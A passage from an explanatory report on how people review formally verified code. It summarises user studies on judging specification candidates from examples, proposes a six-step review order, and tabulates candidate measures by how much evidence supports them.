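Examples helped in every row, though with groups of this size a difference of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. In the first task, 19 of the 50 people who read the candidates chose a pattern that accepts only words of even length. None of the 13 who regularly used patterns of this kind got both that task and the dates task right. On the access rules, people who judged examples were also more likely to reject every candidate, including the correct one. Rejecting them all takes more time, but it is safer than accepting a rule with an unnoticed gap.

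In a third study, novices using pick got 56 per cent of temporal logic tasks right, compared with about 44 per cent for trained people in earlier research. The comparison is loose because the trained people wrote their own formulas, while the novices only had to narrow down a list.

The method works only for languages in which a program can compute how two candidates differ, which rules out many software specifications. Comparing candidates also can't reveal a condition that all of them lack. Mutation could supply examples in that case, as with the ladder that needs 462 rungs and gets none, but nobody seems to have tested whether such examples help people find faults in Dafny specifications.

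### A review order for verified code

These results suggest working in the following order, so that people don't spend hours on a specification that a program could have shown to be faulty:

1. Confirm that the proof covers the version and configuration in use, and have the tools list everything it assumes without proof.
2. Compare the assumptions about hardware, devices and surrounding software with the actual product.
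3. Run tests with known answers, and search for changed versions of the code that still pass verification.
4. Show the resulting examples to someone who knows what the software is for, and ask whether each output is acceptable.
5. Have that person write down what the software must and must not do before reading the specification, then look for each item in it. This makes a missing condition easier to notice, though the experiments above did not test it.
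6. Review the unverified code as ordinary code.

The proof itself isn't on the list. For a large system, reviewers can use the triage formula to decide which parts of steps 5 and 6 to do first. Some of the measures that could support these steps have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Measure or aid | Where it could help | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of definitions behind a statement | Estimating reading time for a specification | No, only against proof length |
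| Symbols and nesting in a specification | Estimating the risk of missed faults | Yes, with no significant effect on short specifications |
| Share of changed programs that fail verification | Finding specifications with gaps | No, only against other automatic checks |
| Examples that separate candidate versions | Judging what a specification permits | Yes, with better accuracy on several small tasks |
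| Complexity measures for ordinary code | Ordering review of assembly and boot code | Yes, with mixed results, and mostly on other kinds of code |
| Number of stated assumptions | Estimating the work in step 2 | No |

The last measure would be particularly easy to misuse. Developers could shorten the list of assumptions by merging several into one or leaving some unstated. seL4's long list is more useful to a reviewer than a short one that omits the network card.
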